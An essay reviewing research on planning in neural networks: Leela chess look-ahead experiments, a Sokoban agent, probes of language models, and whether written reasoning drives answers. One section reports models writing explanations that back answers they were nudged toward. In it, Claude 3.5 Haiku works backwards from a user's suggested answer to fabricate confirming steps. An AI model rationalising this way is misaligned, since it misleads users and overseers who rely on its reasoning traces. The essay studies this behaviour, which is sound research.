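The Leela network in the studies below is a transformer, the same general type of network that language models use, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. But it isn't a language model. It has one list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each token, and every square can draw on every other. Its training is different too. If the search program visited move m a total of N(m) times, the training target for that move is

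q(m) = N(m) / (total visits to all moves)

and training lowers −Σ q(m) log p(m), where p(m) is the probability that the network gives the move. A language model's training has the same form, but its target is the next token in a text. Leela's network learns to guess in one pass what a search would conclude after exploring many positions.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how far this kind of imitation can go. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a top chess engine that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, their software ran the network on every legal move and chose the one with the highest estimate. The network reached a grandmaster-level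 rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the chess website Lichess.

This table gives the ratings from the team's own tournament and the share of 10,000 puzzles that each system solved. The ratings aren't comparable with ratings from games against people.

| System | Search program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, using move probabilities | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
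| Leela, using estimates of who will win | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

Memorization can't explain these scores, because only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in DeepMind's training data, and almost every new game soon reaches a position the network has never seen. Ruoss and colleagues say their system plays without "explicit search", which is true in the sense that nothing outside the network generates later moves. But the software scores every legal move and keeps the best, so it runs Karnofsky's loop at a depth of one move. Stockfish did the deeper comparisons before training, and the network learned to approximate their results.

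The network might do that by looking ahead internally or by recognising features that usually go with a good evaluation, and we can't tell which from its playing strength.

### The square where a later move will land

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network looks ahead on its own, without the search program. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the first player's second turn. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles that the full-size network got wrong, because they wouldn't know which continuation to look for. This left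 about 22,500 puzzles.

In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

The researchers tested this with causal interventions. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the full-size network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the full-size network on the original position while replacing the numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. Doing this at layer 10 to the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce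 a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, produced an average drop of only 0.55, which would reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

Information about h4 also has to reach g6, because the network scores a move using only the squares where it starts and ends. One attention head often carries it there. Each attention head in this network has 4,096 entries (64 × 64), which set how much information each square takes from each other square and from itself. Jenner and colleagues set only the entry linking the third move's square to the first move's to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50 to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a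 much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. For instance, a "knight head" links squares a knight's move apart. These heads seem to help the network work out what a piece could do after making the third move. When the researchers stopped the heads for that piece type from reading the square where the piece would land, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested, all of which had continuations longer than three moves. Blocking heads for other piece types made little difference.

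A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The puzzles were highly atypical. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square. The network was also an older version of Leela, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper by Leela's developers.

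### Multi-move patterns

Erik Jenner also posted about the study on the discussion site LessWrong under the same title, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. One commenter suspected that the network had only learned to recognise patterns several moves long. For example, it might learn that moving a knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, it can't escape to g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, the network would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the rook, or a black knight that guards h4.

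A network like this has to encode whether the rook can use h4. Interfering with its information about h4 would therefore spoil its answer, even if it had never calculated the sequence of moves.

The commenter cares about how well the network generalises. A network that works through the moves can detect that a bishop will block the checkmate even if it has never seen that defence, as long as it has learned how bishops move. If the network relies on patterns instead, its training has to have included this exception.

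Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network might learn the knight pattern for exactly those squares, for their mirror image too, or for rook checkmates in general, up to a procedure that works for anything. He guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle. He also thought the attention heads were evidence against a narrow reading, because the same heads help to consider future moves in a wide range of positions.

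The commenter proposed an experiment to test whether the network looks ahead or relies on patterns. Researchers would train a network both to choose moves and to say whether a position contains a forced checkmate, but leave one tactic out of the checkmate training. The network would still learn to play that tactic. If it looks ahead, it can follow the moves it would play and recognise the checkmate at the end, whereas a network that relies on patterns should miss it. Jenner expected the network to succeed with a very narrow tactic but was less sure about a broad one, so the test might not have settled their disagreement.

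The commenter is right that the interventions show which information the network uses, but not how it worked that information out. But if Leela had only many separate patterns, it would be surprising for one attention entry to matter so much in so many different positions. A network can look ahead using shortcuts that work only in chess, and the evidence fits this better than a general procedure for thinking ahead.

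### From one line of play to several

Jenner claimed only lookahead, not search, because the study followed a single line of play in each puzzle. Search would mean comparing several lines. His post explains that a network could instead examine one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on some safe move without examining where that led. He strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

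Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the network on 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, A and B, where it gave each first move a probability of about one half. Interfering with the network's activations for the square where line B's first move would land made it more likely to choose line A, as expected. Interfering with those for the square of line B's third move often had the same effect. The later move in line B therefore affected the network's choice between the two first moves.

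This experiment is close to the test of whether a network giving driving directions compares two bridges. It is better evidence of comparing possible futures than any of the experiments on rhymes. The search is still small, with two lines and one later move in each, and the effects were smaller than in puzzles with only one good line. The attention head seemed to carry information back separately within each line, so the network may score each first move using the later move in its line, then choose the first move with the higher score.

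Cruz also looked for moves further ahead and found signs of the seventh, the first player's fourth turn. The probe was less accurate for more distant moves, and its accuracy for the seventh was low, though better than on an untrained network. Interfering with the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others, depending on which squares the moves shared. Looking seven moves ahead is therefore near the network's limit on selected puzzles rather than its usual depth.

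The results for the opponent's moves are harder to explain, because we would expect lookahead to depend on how the opponent replies. A probe could read these moves from the network, but interfering with their squares had little direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues saw the same thing and suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz leaves open whether the network's behaviour is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

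### Solutions that the network finds but doesn't play

A network that finds the right move by looking ahead may still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each layer by skipping what the later layers would add and passing the activity to the part of the network that scores moves. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after an earlier layer but not after the last one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

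They repeated Jenner's experiments on these unsolved puzzles and found much the same pattern. The third move's square had an unusually large effect, the same attention entry mattered, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. The network seemed to have looked ahead successfully. Yet in 68.3 percent of cases it chose a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, although most of the correct moves were checks, captures or both.

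Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they shifted the network's activity at layer 13 so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes. It's less clear that the shift only let the network play solutions it had already found, because on a general set of puzzles it also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a less cautious network should do better on them anyway.

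When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1 percent of the search's visits on average, so the training target didn't cause the forgetting. The network had probably learned to prefer safe moves because they usually work in ordinary positions. If language models behave similarly, a model might work out what the tenant should do and still recommend something safer and less useful, so poor advice wouldn't prove that the model hadn't looked ahead.

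### A Sokoban network that learned without a search to imitate

Leela's network learns from the results of a search program, so it might look ahead only because its training rewards imitating one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had no search program to imitate. It plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It learned by reinforcement learning, and its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what its moves would do. The network is recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory that it updates repeatedly, here three times before each move.

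The researchers say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict two things from the memory for each square: whether and from which side the player would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction the player would later push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

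The arrows also showed several routes growing at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, which resembles a standard method called bidirectional search. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was impossible, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, giving the network 15 extra updates, the predicted routes became more accurate.

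Bush and colleagues then built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally took. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's memory for squares on the short route, and added the weights for a direction to its memory for a square where the long route began. When they made these changes at the last layer, the network moved the player along the long route in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of attempts, respectively.

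The routes in the network's memory therefore help control what it does. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples of arrows that changed. But dropping a blocked route for a longer one is what we would expect from search, and the network wasn't copying a search program.

### What carries over to language models

Some language models can play chess too. Ruoss and colleagues gave their puzzles to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, with each game's moves written out as text. The model solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles. The move-choosing part of AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier chess program, solved 56.1 percent without search. The comparison is rough, and the score doesn't show how the language model chose its moves.

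In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with the same design as a language model and looked inside them. In one task, the prompt lists the links in a network of numbered points, in random order, and the model must write a path from point 1 to point 2. Given the links 1–5, 5–8, 8–2, 1–9, 9–4 and 4–2, it could answer "1 5 8 2" or "1 9 4 2". Every problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. The researchers wanted to know whether a model about to write one correct path also represented the other, an ability they call branch awareness.

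They trained further networks to compress the model's activity on the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for whole paths. Then they measured the mutual information between the codes,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

which is zero when knowing one code says nothing about the other. On problems with four-point paths, the activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. The model solved 92 percent of these problems. With six-point paths the ratio was only 1.45, and the model solved 60 percent.

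The models also prepared for later steps when the task required it. On the four-point paths, their activity on the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, perhaps because they worked backwards from the goal. In an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, their activity contained only about a fifth as much information about what they would do ten tokens later as about the next token.

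These results suggest that a language model can represent a correct answer it doesn't give, but they don't show that it compared that answer with the one it gave. If either path could come next, a model that predicts well should give some probability to the first step of each, so ordinary training would reward it for representing both. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Unlike Cruz in chess, they also didn't interfere with the unused path to see whether the answer changed.

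The chess studies do show that a transformer can look a few moves ahead in one forward pass. This limits Kambhampati's argument about constant time per token, because a fixed number of layers still allows some lookahead.

Whether a language model has learned to look ahead when it gives advice depends partly on its training. Leela's network learns directly from the results of search, and nearly all of its training concerns one game. Text records the results of people's planning much less directly, mixed with everything else people write, so a language model may be able to give advice by retrieval, without planning. Reinforcement learning on reasoning is more like the Sokoban network's training because it rewards success, but a reasoning model can plan in its written text instead of inside the network.

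Chess may also favour lookahead more than most tasks do. Jenner points out that its states and actions are clearly defined, that much stronger engines can supply the correct reason for a move, and that the mechanisms he found were much less common in random positions than in the chosen puzzles. Cruz could interfere with a later move because the network keeps information about each move at that move's square. Nobody knows whether or where a language model represents the landlord ignoring the tenant's letter, so researchers can't yet change that one consequence and see whether the model recommends something else.

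## Whether written reasoning does the planning

Leela's network has to fit any lookahead into one forward pass. A reasoning model can also use the text it writes before answering. It could write down a possible step, work out what would follow, and go back if the result is bad. The search would then take place in the text, which would help explain why models improved so much on planning problems once developers trained them to reason in writing.

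The model might use the written comparison to reach its answer, or it might settle on an answer first and write the comparison afterwards. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have studied when the answer first appears inside the network and whether the content of the text affects it.

### A search in writing

Here is an invented piece of reasoning, much shorter than a real one, about the three-block problem. C starts on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C.

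> B and C are both clear, so I could stack B on C now. Then B is on C and C is on A. Next I need A, but it's at the bottom. I'd have to take B off again, so that's no good. Back to the start. What has to happen before I can lift A? C has to come off. Unstack C and put it down. Now all three are on the table. If I put A on B first, I can't lift B, so B goes on C first and then A on B. Check: B is on C, A is on B. Done.

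In the text, the model tries out a first move, predicts the result and rejects the move. It then works backwards from what A needs and compares two orders for the last two steps. If each sentence affects what the model writes next, this process is search, even if no single forward pass computes more than one step ahead.

Real traces (chains of thought) contain similar passages. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) read traces of DeepSeek's models and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, working on Blocksworld under misleading names. The models first compared the initial state with the goal, then alternated between working backwards from the goal and trying actions to see what they led to. In the second half of the traces, they built a plan, checked it, and rebuilt it when a step turned out to be impossible.

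A model could produce all of this without searching, because people write "back to the start" when they solve problems, and the model has learned from their writing. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to stop describing such text as thinking. They object, for example, to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model. People usually write "aha" when they have just realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes it, the next forward pass differs from the last one only in having one more token as input.

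### When the answer appears

If a model has solved a problem before it starts writing, its internal activity at that point should contain the answer. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 tasks with the open reasoning model Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. They used probes on the internal activity at every token of the reasoning to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

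In one task, Parity, models must say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. They did little better than guessing when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. When they could write, they went through the list digit by digit. Just after the smaller model processed the second-to-last digit, the probe's score for the right answer was 0.51 (guessing would give 0.5). After the last digit, it was 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 0.51 and 0.94.

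The probes found no sign that the models had the answer early, before writing out the calculation, though a probe can miss information that the network holds in a form the probe can't read. The models therefore seem to need the text to reach the answer. But counting digits involves no choice between courses of action, so this is evidence that the models use the text to calculate, and it doesn't show whether they use it to plan.

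On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe did well within the first few tokens, both on commonsense questions and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Xu and colleagues call this a coarse "gist" of the answer, because the probe's early guesses were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. Whenever the probe was very confident within five tokens, they cut off the reasoning and had the model answer at once. This happened on 16.2 percent of the commonsense questions, 12.4 percent of the exam questions and none of the Parity problems. The model's average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points, so thousands of tokens of reasoning would apparently have made almost no difference on the questions where it was cut off.

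The probes found little sign of an outline for the reasoning itself. They could usually narrow down the next two tokens to five candidates, but did worse further ahead, except on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. They predicted the length of the reasoning well for Parity, but that length grows with the list, so the probe could simply be detecting the length of the list. They predicted it badly for Cycle, where the prompt lists links that form either one large ring or two smaller ones, and the model must determine whether two points are in the same ring. The length of the reasoning in Cycle depends on how far apart the points are, which the model can determine only by following the links.

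Xu and colleagues also found that a few places in a trace matter much more than the rest. Qwen3-32B's traces averaged more than 7,000 tokens, but the model's uncertainty at the 100 tokens where it was least certain predicted whether an answer was right better than its average uncertainty over the whole trace. This is roughly what we would expect if traces were mostly routine steps with an occasional decision, though it doesn't show that the model compared alternatives at those points.

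### What reasoning does to a renamed action

Obfuscated Blocksworld requires more choices than Parity, and the model first has to work out what the names mean. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B 300 four-block problems, each under 15 sets of substitute names. It solved 96 percent of the problems with ordinary names and 35 percent with PlanBench's misleading ones, where "attack" means pick up. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without reasoning training, solved 38 percent with ordinary names and none with the misleading ones. QwQ wrote about 3,600 tokens per problem with ordinary names, and typically 15,000 to 20,000 when it solved one with misleading names.

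QwQ's success rate depended heavily on the names of the actions. It solved only 5 percent of the problems when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune", but 48 percent when they were "whisper", "banish", "entangle" and "unmask". The researchers think that words with a shared subject are harder to separate from their usual meanings. With random strings as names, QwQ solved 65 percent, because it recognised Blocksworld and translated the names, usually within about 2,000 tokens. The researchers left the random-string version out of their analysis of the network.

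To see how QwQ's representation of an action changed during its reasoning, they recorded the network's activity wherever a trace mentioned one of the four actions. For each action, they averaged this activity over many traces and subtracted the average for all four, which left a pattern distinguishing that action from the others. They compared the pattern for "attack" with the one for "illuminate", which also means "pick up" but belongs to a different set of names. The two patterns grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens into the reasoning, while patterns for different actions moved apart. The network was representing "attack" less as an act of violence and more by its role in the puzzle. The change levelled off around the point where QwQ stopped examining single actions and began to build chains of them.

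In effect, QwQ seems to give the actions easier names in its internal activity, without writing those names down.

The researchers then tested whether these patterns help the model solve problems. They took patterns from late in successful traces and mixed them into the early part of new ones, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At a single layer, they replaced the activity h at each mention of an action with

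h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

where v is the late pattern for that action, and rescaled the result to the size of h. QwQ then carried on reasoning by itself. If the late patterns are useful, having them early should raise its accuracy.

Adding the patterns improved accuracy slightly. The best version, which used patterns averaged over all the sets of names, raised it by 1.8 percentage points on average, while random patterns at the same layer lowered it by 0.4. With PlanBench's original names the gain reached 11 points, but that is the best result from four layers. Three of the eight comparisons with real patterns passed a one-sided significance test, and none would have passed after correction for multiple comparisons. Patterns assigned to the wrong actions also helped at some later layers, which the researchers can't fully explain. In a separate test, subtracting the patterns lowered QwQ's accuracy by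 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones, which is a little more convincing.

I find the comparison with QwQ's base model, the network before its training in reasoning, more informative. When the base model was given QwQ's reasoning traces, its patterns changed in nearly the same way as QwQ's, only a bit more slowly. So the base model could already adapt, and the training in reasoning taught it to write enough text to use that ability.

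The study is good evidence that written reasoning changes how the network represents a problem, but weaker evidence that this change produces the solutions. The patterns capture something closer to learning the rules than to planning with them. The study also did not test whether changing a rejected plan in the text would lead QwQ to give a different final plan.

### Mazes solved after irrelevant reasoning

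Because 15,000 tokens of rambling English are too hard to check step by step, Kambhampati's group turned to reasoning that a program could check. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Before each path, the training text contained a full record of an A* search, a method that always extends the most promising partial route. For example, the entry "close 3 5 c4 c7" means that the search has finished with the cell at (3, 5), which is four steps from the start and an estimated seven from the goal. The researchers wrote a program that replays such a record and marks it invalid if an entry is illegal or if the record leads to a different path from the one the network gives.

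They then trained other networks on the same mazes after shuffling the search records. Each maze kept its correct path, but the search shown before that path came from a different maze. For each type of maze, this table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that the networks solved. All the networks had trained only on the first type.

| Text before the path in training | Same type | Many short dead ends | Long corridors | Open caves |
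|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Search of this maze | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Search of another maze | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The network trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid search, but it did about as well as the one trained on correct records and far better than the one that wrote nothing before answering. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths then raised the shuffled-record network's score on the first type of maze from 83.3 to 99.5 percent, though it still never wrote a valid search. The score of the network trained on correct records rose from 79.9 to 89.6 percent. In another pair of networks, trained on a different type of maze, the same reward raised the share of mazes solved by the network with correct records from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of its solutions that followed a valid search fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

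These results show that written text can help even when it doesn't record a real search. It's less clear why an irrelevant record helps. Every extra token gives the network another forward pass, so the network might work out the path internally while it writes about a different maze. Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that the text brings a problem closer to the ones the network saw in training. Networks trained on a mixture of correct and shuffled records did worse than networks trained on either kind alone, which suggests that consistency matters.

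The experiment is weaker evidence about models like QwQ. Its networks had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, although the group reports broadly similar results after further training of Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model. We would also expect a network trained on shuffled records to learn to ignore them, and that doesn't tell us whether a network trained on correct records ignores them too. On the type of maze it was trained on, 97.7 percent of the solutions from the network with correct records followed a completely valid search, which would be surprising if it made no use of the search.

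On harder problems, a correct answer was poor evidence that the written search was correct. Another network was trained on mazes whose search records ran to at most 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9 percent of its correct paths followed a valid search. On mazes that required records of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved only 16.2 percent, and barely half of those solutions followed a valid search. The test is strict, because one wrong entry among hundreds makes a record invalid, and the network could still have used a search with one mistake to find the right path.

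The length of the text was also a poor sign of how much work a problem required. When the group gave an empty grid, which A* can solve with almost no search, to a network trained on complicated mazes, the network often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

### Reasoning backwards from a suggested answer

In the shuffled mazes, the text was unrelated to the answer. In other cases, the answer determines the text. Turpin and colleagues (2023) nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models frequently wrote explanations that supported those answers. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that newer reasoning models also don't always mention what influenced them. Suppose the tenant adds that her brother thinks she should sue straight away. The model recommends suing and gives three legal reasons, without mentioning her brother. If it would have recommended a letter had she not mentioned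 his opinion, the three reasons don't explain why it recommended suing.

Lindsey and colleagues, the Anthropic team behind the rabbit experiment, traced a case like this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model a calculation it couldn't do and an answer the user claimed to have found. Claude worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate result that would produce it, then wrote the steps in the normal order. For example, suppose the last step is to multiply a hard-to-compute number by 5, and the user has suggested 4. Since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, the model can write that the hard number is 0.8, multiply by 5, and appear to confirm the user's answer.

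Maar and colleagues argue that this kind of rationalising is planning in the same sense as in their rhymes. The model must have the suggested answer available before it writes the explanation, and the answer then shapes the steps that lead up to it. They are right on that definition, and an explanation can be much longer than a line of verse. But the suggestion stays in the prompt, so the network can attend to it at any point, just as it can attend to a rhyme word. A biased explanation alone therefore doesn't show that the model settled on its answer early. Tracing the backward step from answer to explanation inside the network is better evidence that the answer determined the steps.

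In these cases, the model plans a justification. Claude chose 0.8 because it would lead to agreement with the user, which fits the ordinary meaning of planning. If the user had suggested 3, the same process would have produced 0.6, and the true value of the hard number would not have affected either choice. In the tenant's case, the model would have planned an argument for suing, but not how to get her deposit back. Someone reading the trace could see real signs of planning and still be wrong about what the model had planned.

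Written reasoning does seem to mislead readers. In an experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, people who couldn't check a model's answers trusted them more when they also saw its reasoning or a summary of it, whether the answers were right or wrong. In another of the group's studies, R1's long, meandering traces were the most useful for training smaller models, but people rated them the hardest to interpret.

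### First steps that don't fit the later plan

Even without a misleading hint, the beginning of a trace may be a poor guide to where the model ends up. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, offer an explanation. They start from a theoretical argument that training a network to predict the next token also trains it to anticipate whole continuations. In simplified form, the probability of the next token x after a prompt I is

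P(x | I) = Σ P(x | s) P(s | I)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations s. A network like this has expectations about the whole answer before it writes the first word. It should weigh the continuations by Bayes' rule, P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) × P(s). The first factor measures how well the continuation fits this particular prompt, and the second how common such continuations are in general.

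Yan and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because a person wrote the prompt. People write a little differently from language models, so a human prompt leaves the model less certain about which continuation fits, and it relies more on what is common in general. As the model writes, its own text makes up more of the context, the fit to the prompt becomes clearer, and the plan shifts. The first steps then belong to a plan the model no longer follows.

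The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model. In the first experiment, each model listed 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, and the researchers tried to predict later guesses from the network's activity at each comma. As in other studies, predictions were much less accurate for guesses further ahead. But predictions of the third guess ahead improved as the list grew. Late in the list, the activity accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in Llama's guesses and nearly all of it in Qwen's.

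This fits the idea of a plan that becomes stable, but it would also fit a model that falls into a repeating pattern. Repetition is a real possibility because the models always picked the most probable token. A list that keeps repeating 170, 165, 180 is easy to predict several steps ahead even if the model has no plan.

In the second experiment, the models received 64 numbers drawn at random around some average and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number was −1.9 on average, and its later numbers moved back towards 10. When it received 64 of its own earlier numbers instead, its first number averaged 9.4, as the account predicts. But Llama did worse with its own numbers when the true average was −30. For Qwen, switching to its own numbers made no statistically significant difference to the first number at any of the seven averages tested.

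Yan and colleagues don't know whether ordinary text follows the same pattern. If it does, some changes of direction in a trace could come from a shifting plan rather than the discovery of a mistake. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of early predictions to the model having no precise long-range plan to begin with. A task with real choices should distinguish the two accounts. If the first is right, the model's later steps should become easier to predict as its own text accumulates. Parity can't distinguish them because the list fixes every choice in advance.

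### What the two sides accept

Kambhampati and colleagues consider it beyond dispute that writing out reasoning helps models, and they accept that a trace can have a meaning people can read. They argue that a trace doesn't need to have such a meaning, so nobody should rely on that meaning. They make an exception for the instructions a model sends to other programs, such as a command to run some code, because these have to make sense outside the model. They also don't object to research on how the text helps the network, which is the subject of the QwQ study.

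Researchers who find that the written reasoning contributes to the answer also acknowledge limits. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied one model on one kind of puzzle, using interventions they call simple, and found that adaptation isn't unique to reasoning models. Xu and colleagues accept that early activity can contain a rough version of the answer on easier questions. Korbak and colleagues (2025), who want developers to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, call the opportunity to do so "fragile".

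Researchers still disagree about how much of the benefit comes from what the text means. I think meaning matters most when later steps need earlier results, as in Parity, but the shuffled mazes show that we can't assume this even for a problem with many steps. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution rather than the reasoning. That works for a maze, where a program can follow the path to the exit, but not for the tenant's letter to her landlord.

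## Planning in realistic requests for advice

Requests for advice rarely have fixed rules and a definite goal, as a maze does. A tenant who wants her deposit back may also want a good reference from her landlord, without saying which matters more. She may have left out important facts, such as whether she signed an inventory when she moved in. Whether a formal letter would work depends on how the landlord reacts, which no validator can predict.

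This makes planning harder, but it can also make it less necessary. A vague goal leaves room for many acceptable answers, and people have already written good answers to most common questions.

### Three requests

If someone asks how to make tomato soup for four, a good answer is almost no evidence of planning, because the model can retrieve nearly everything, including the order of the steps. Recipes already say to add onions before tomatoes because onions take longer to cook, so the model doesn't have to work this out. If there are six guests, it has to multiply the quantities by 1.5. If one of them can't eat dairy, plenty of recipes mention a substitute for cream.

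Another person wants to visit Paris, Lyon, Milan, Venice and Vienna in ten days for €1,500, with a concert in Milan on day 4 and a wedding in Vienna on day 9. A model can recall which cities have good train connections, what hotels usually cost, and that people tend to visit these cities in roughly this order. But with two nights in each city, that order reaches Milan on day 5, after the concert. Only six of the 120 possible orders put Milan second and Vienna last, as the two events would then require, and most of those involve long detours. Spending only one night in Paris would keep the direct route and reach Milan in time, but it would change the date of every later booking, and perhaps the price. A guidebook is unlikely to contain an itinerary for these dates and this budget.

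Suppose the tenant's contract lets the landlord keep her deposit until he finds a new tenant, but he has decided to sell the flat instead. A model can recall the usual advice to collect photographs, send a formal letter with a deadline, and then go to court. But it would have to work out that waiting is useless because there will never be a new tenant. It would also have to consider whether the clause is enforceable, and whether the sale makes the landlord more likely to settle or to disappear with the money.

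His reaction affects the value of each action. If r stands for a possible reaction, the probability that she recovers her money after action a is

P(a) = Σ P(r | a) × P(success | a, r)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a letter he pays with probability 0.5, ignores her with probability 0.3, and claims for a damaged carpet with probability 0.2. If she would still recover the money with probability 0.6 after being ignored and 0.3 after a claim, her overall chance of recovering it, P(a), is 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.74. To choose by consequences, a model would need to make at least a rough version of this calculation for the letter and for some alternative, such as suing at once, and nobody could check the numbers it used.

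### Trips and shopping lists

Researchers have mostly tested requests like the trip, because a program can check the dates and add up the costs. Two early examples are the 2024 benchmarks TravelPlanner and Natural Plan. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, told to reason step by step, solved 8 percent of the Natural Plan trips it was tested on and 34 percent of the calendar problems. A much smaller model trained for the study solved 48 percent of the trips and 40 percent of the calendar problems. The two calendar scores are too close to tell apart, given their margins of error. The smaller model had also learned to translate problems into PDDL for a classical planner, so its scores aren't evidence that the model itself searches for plans.

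*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, requires travel schedules accurate to the minute, whereas TravelPlanner's trips were planned by the day. One sample answer covers a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people. It starts with a train at 06:19, allows five minutes for the 40-metre walk to lunch, and ends with a budget of 2,923 yuan. The benchmark has 120 trips, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. The model must use software tools to look up trains, prices and opening hours, and can make up to 400 calls per task.

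The researchers started each task with basic details, such as a destination and a date. They added personal requests, such as a flight after 7 a.m., and obstacles the user doesn't mention, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. They then adjusted the database until there was exactly one best solution. In some shopping tasks, buying a more expensive item lowers the total because it makes a coupon valid.

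A program checks each trip plan against the user's personal requests and eight aspects of common sense, including opening hours, travel times and correct sums. A plan counts as fully right only if it passes every check. The table shows percentages from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard of March 2026, which includes corrections to some of the shopping answers. The common-sense column gives the average share of the eight aspects that a plan got right.

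| Model | Common sense | All personal requests met | Trip fully right | Shopping fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
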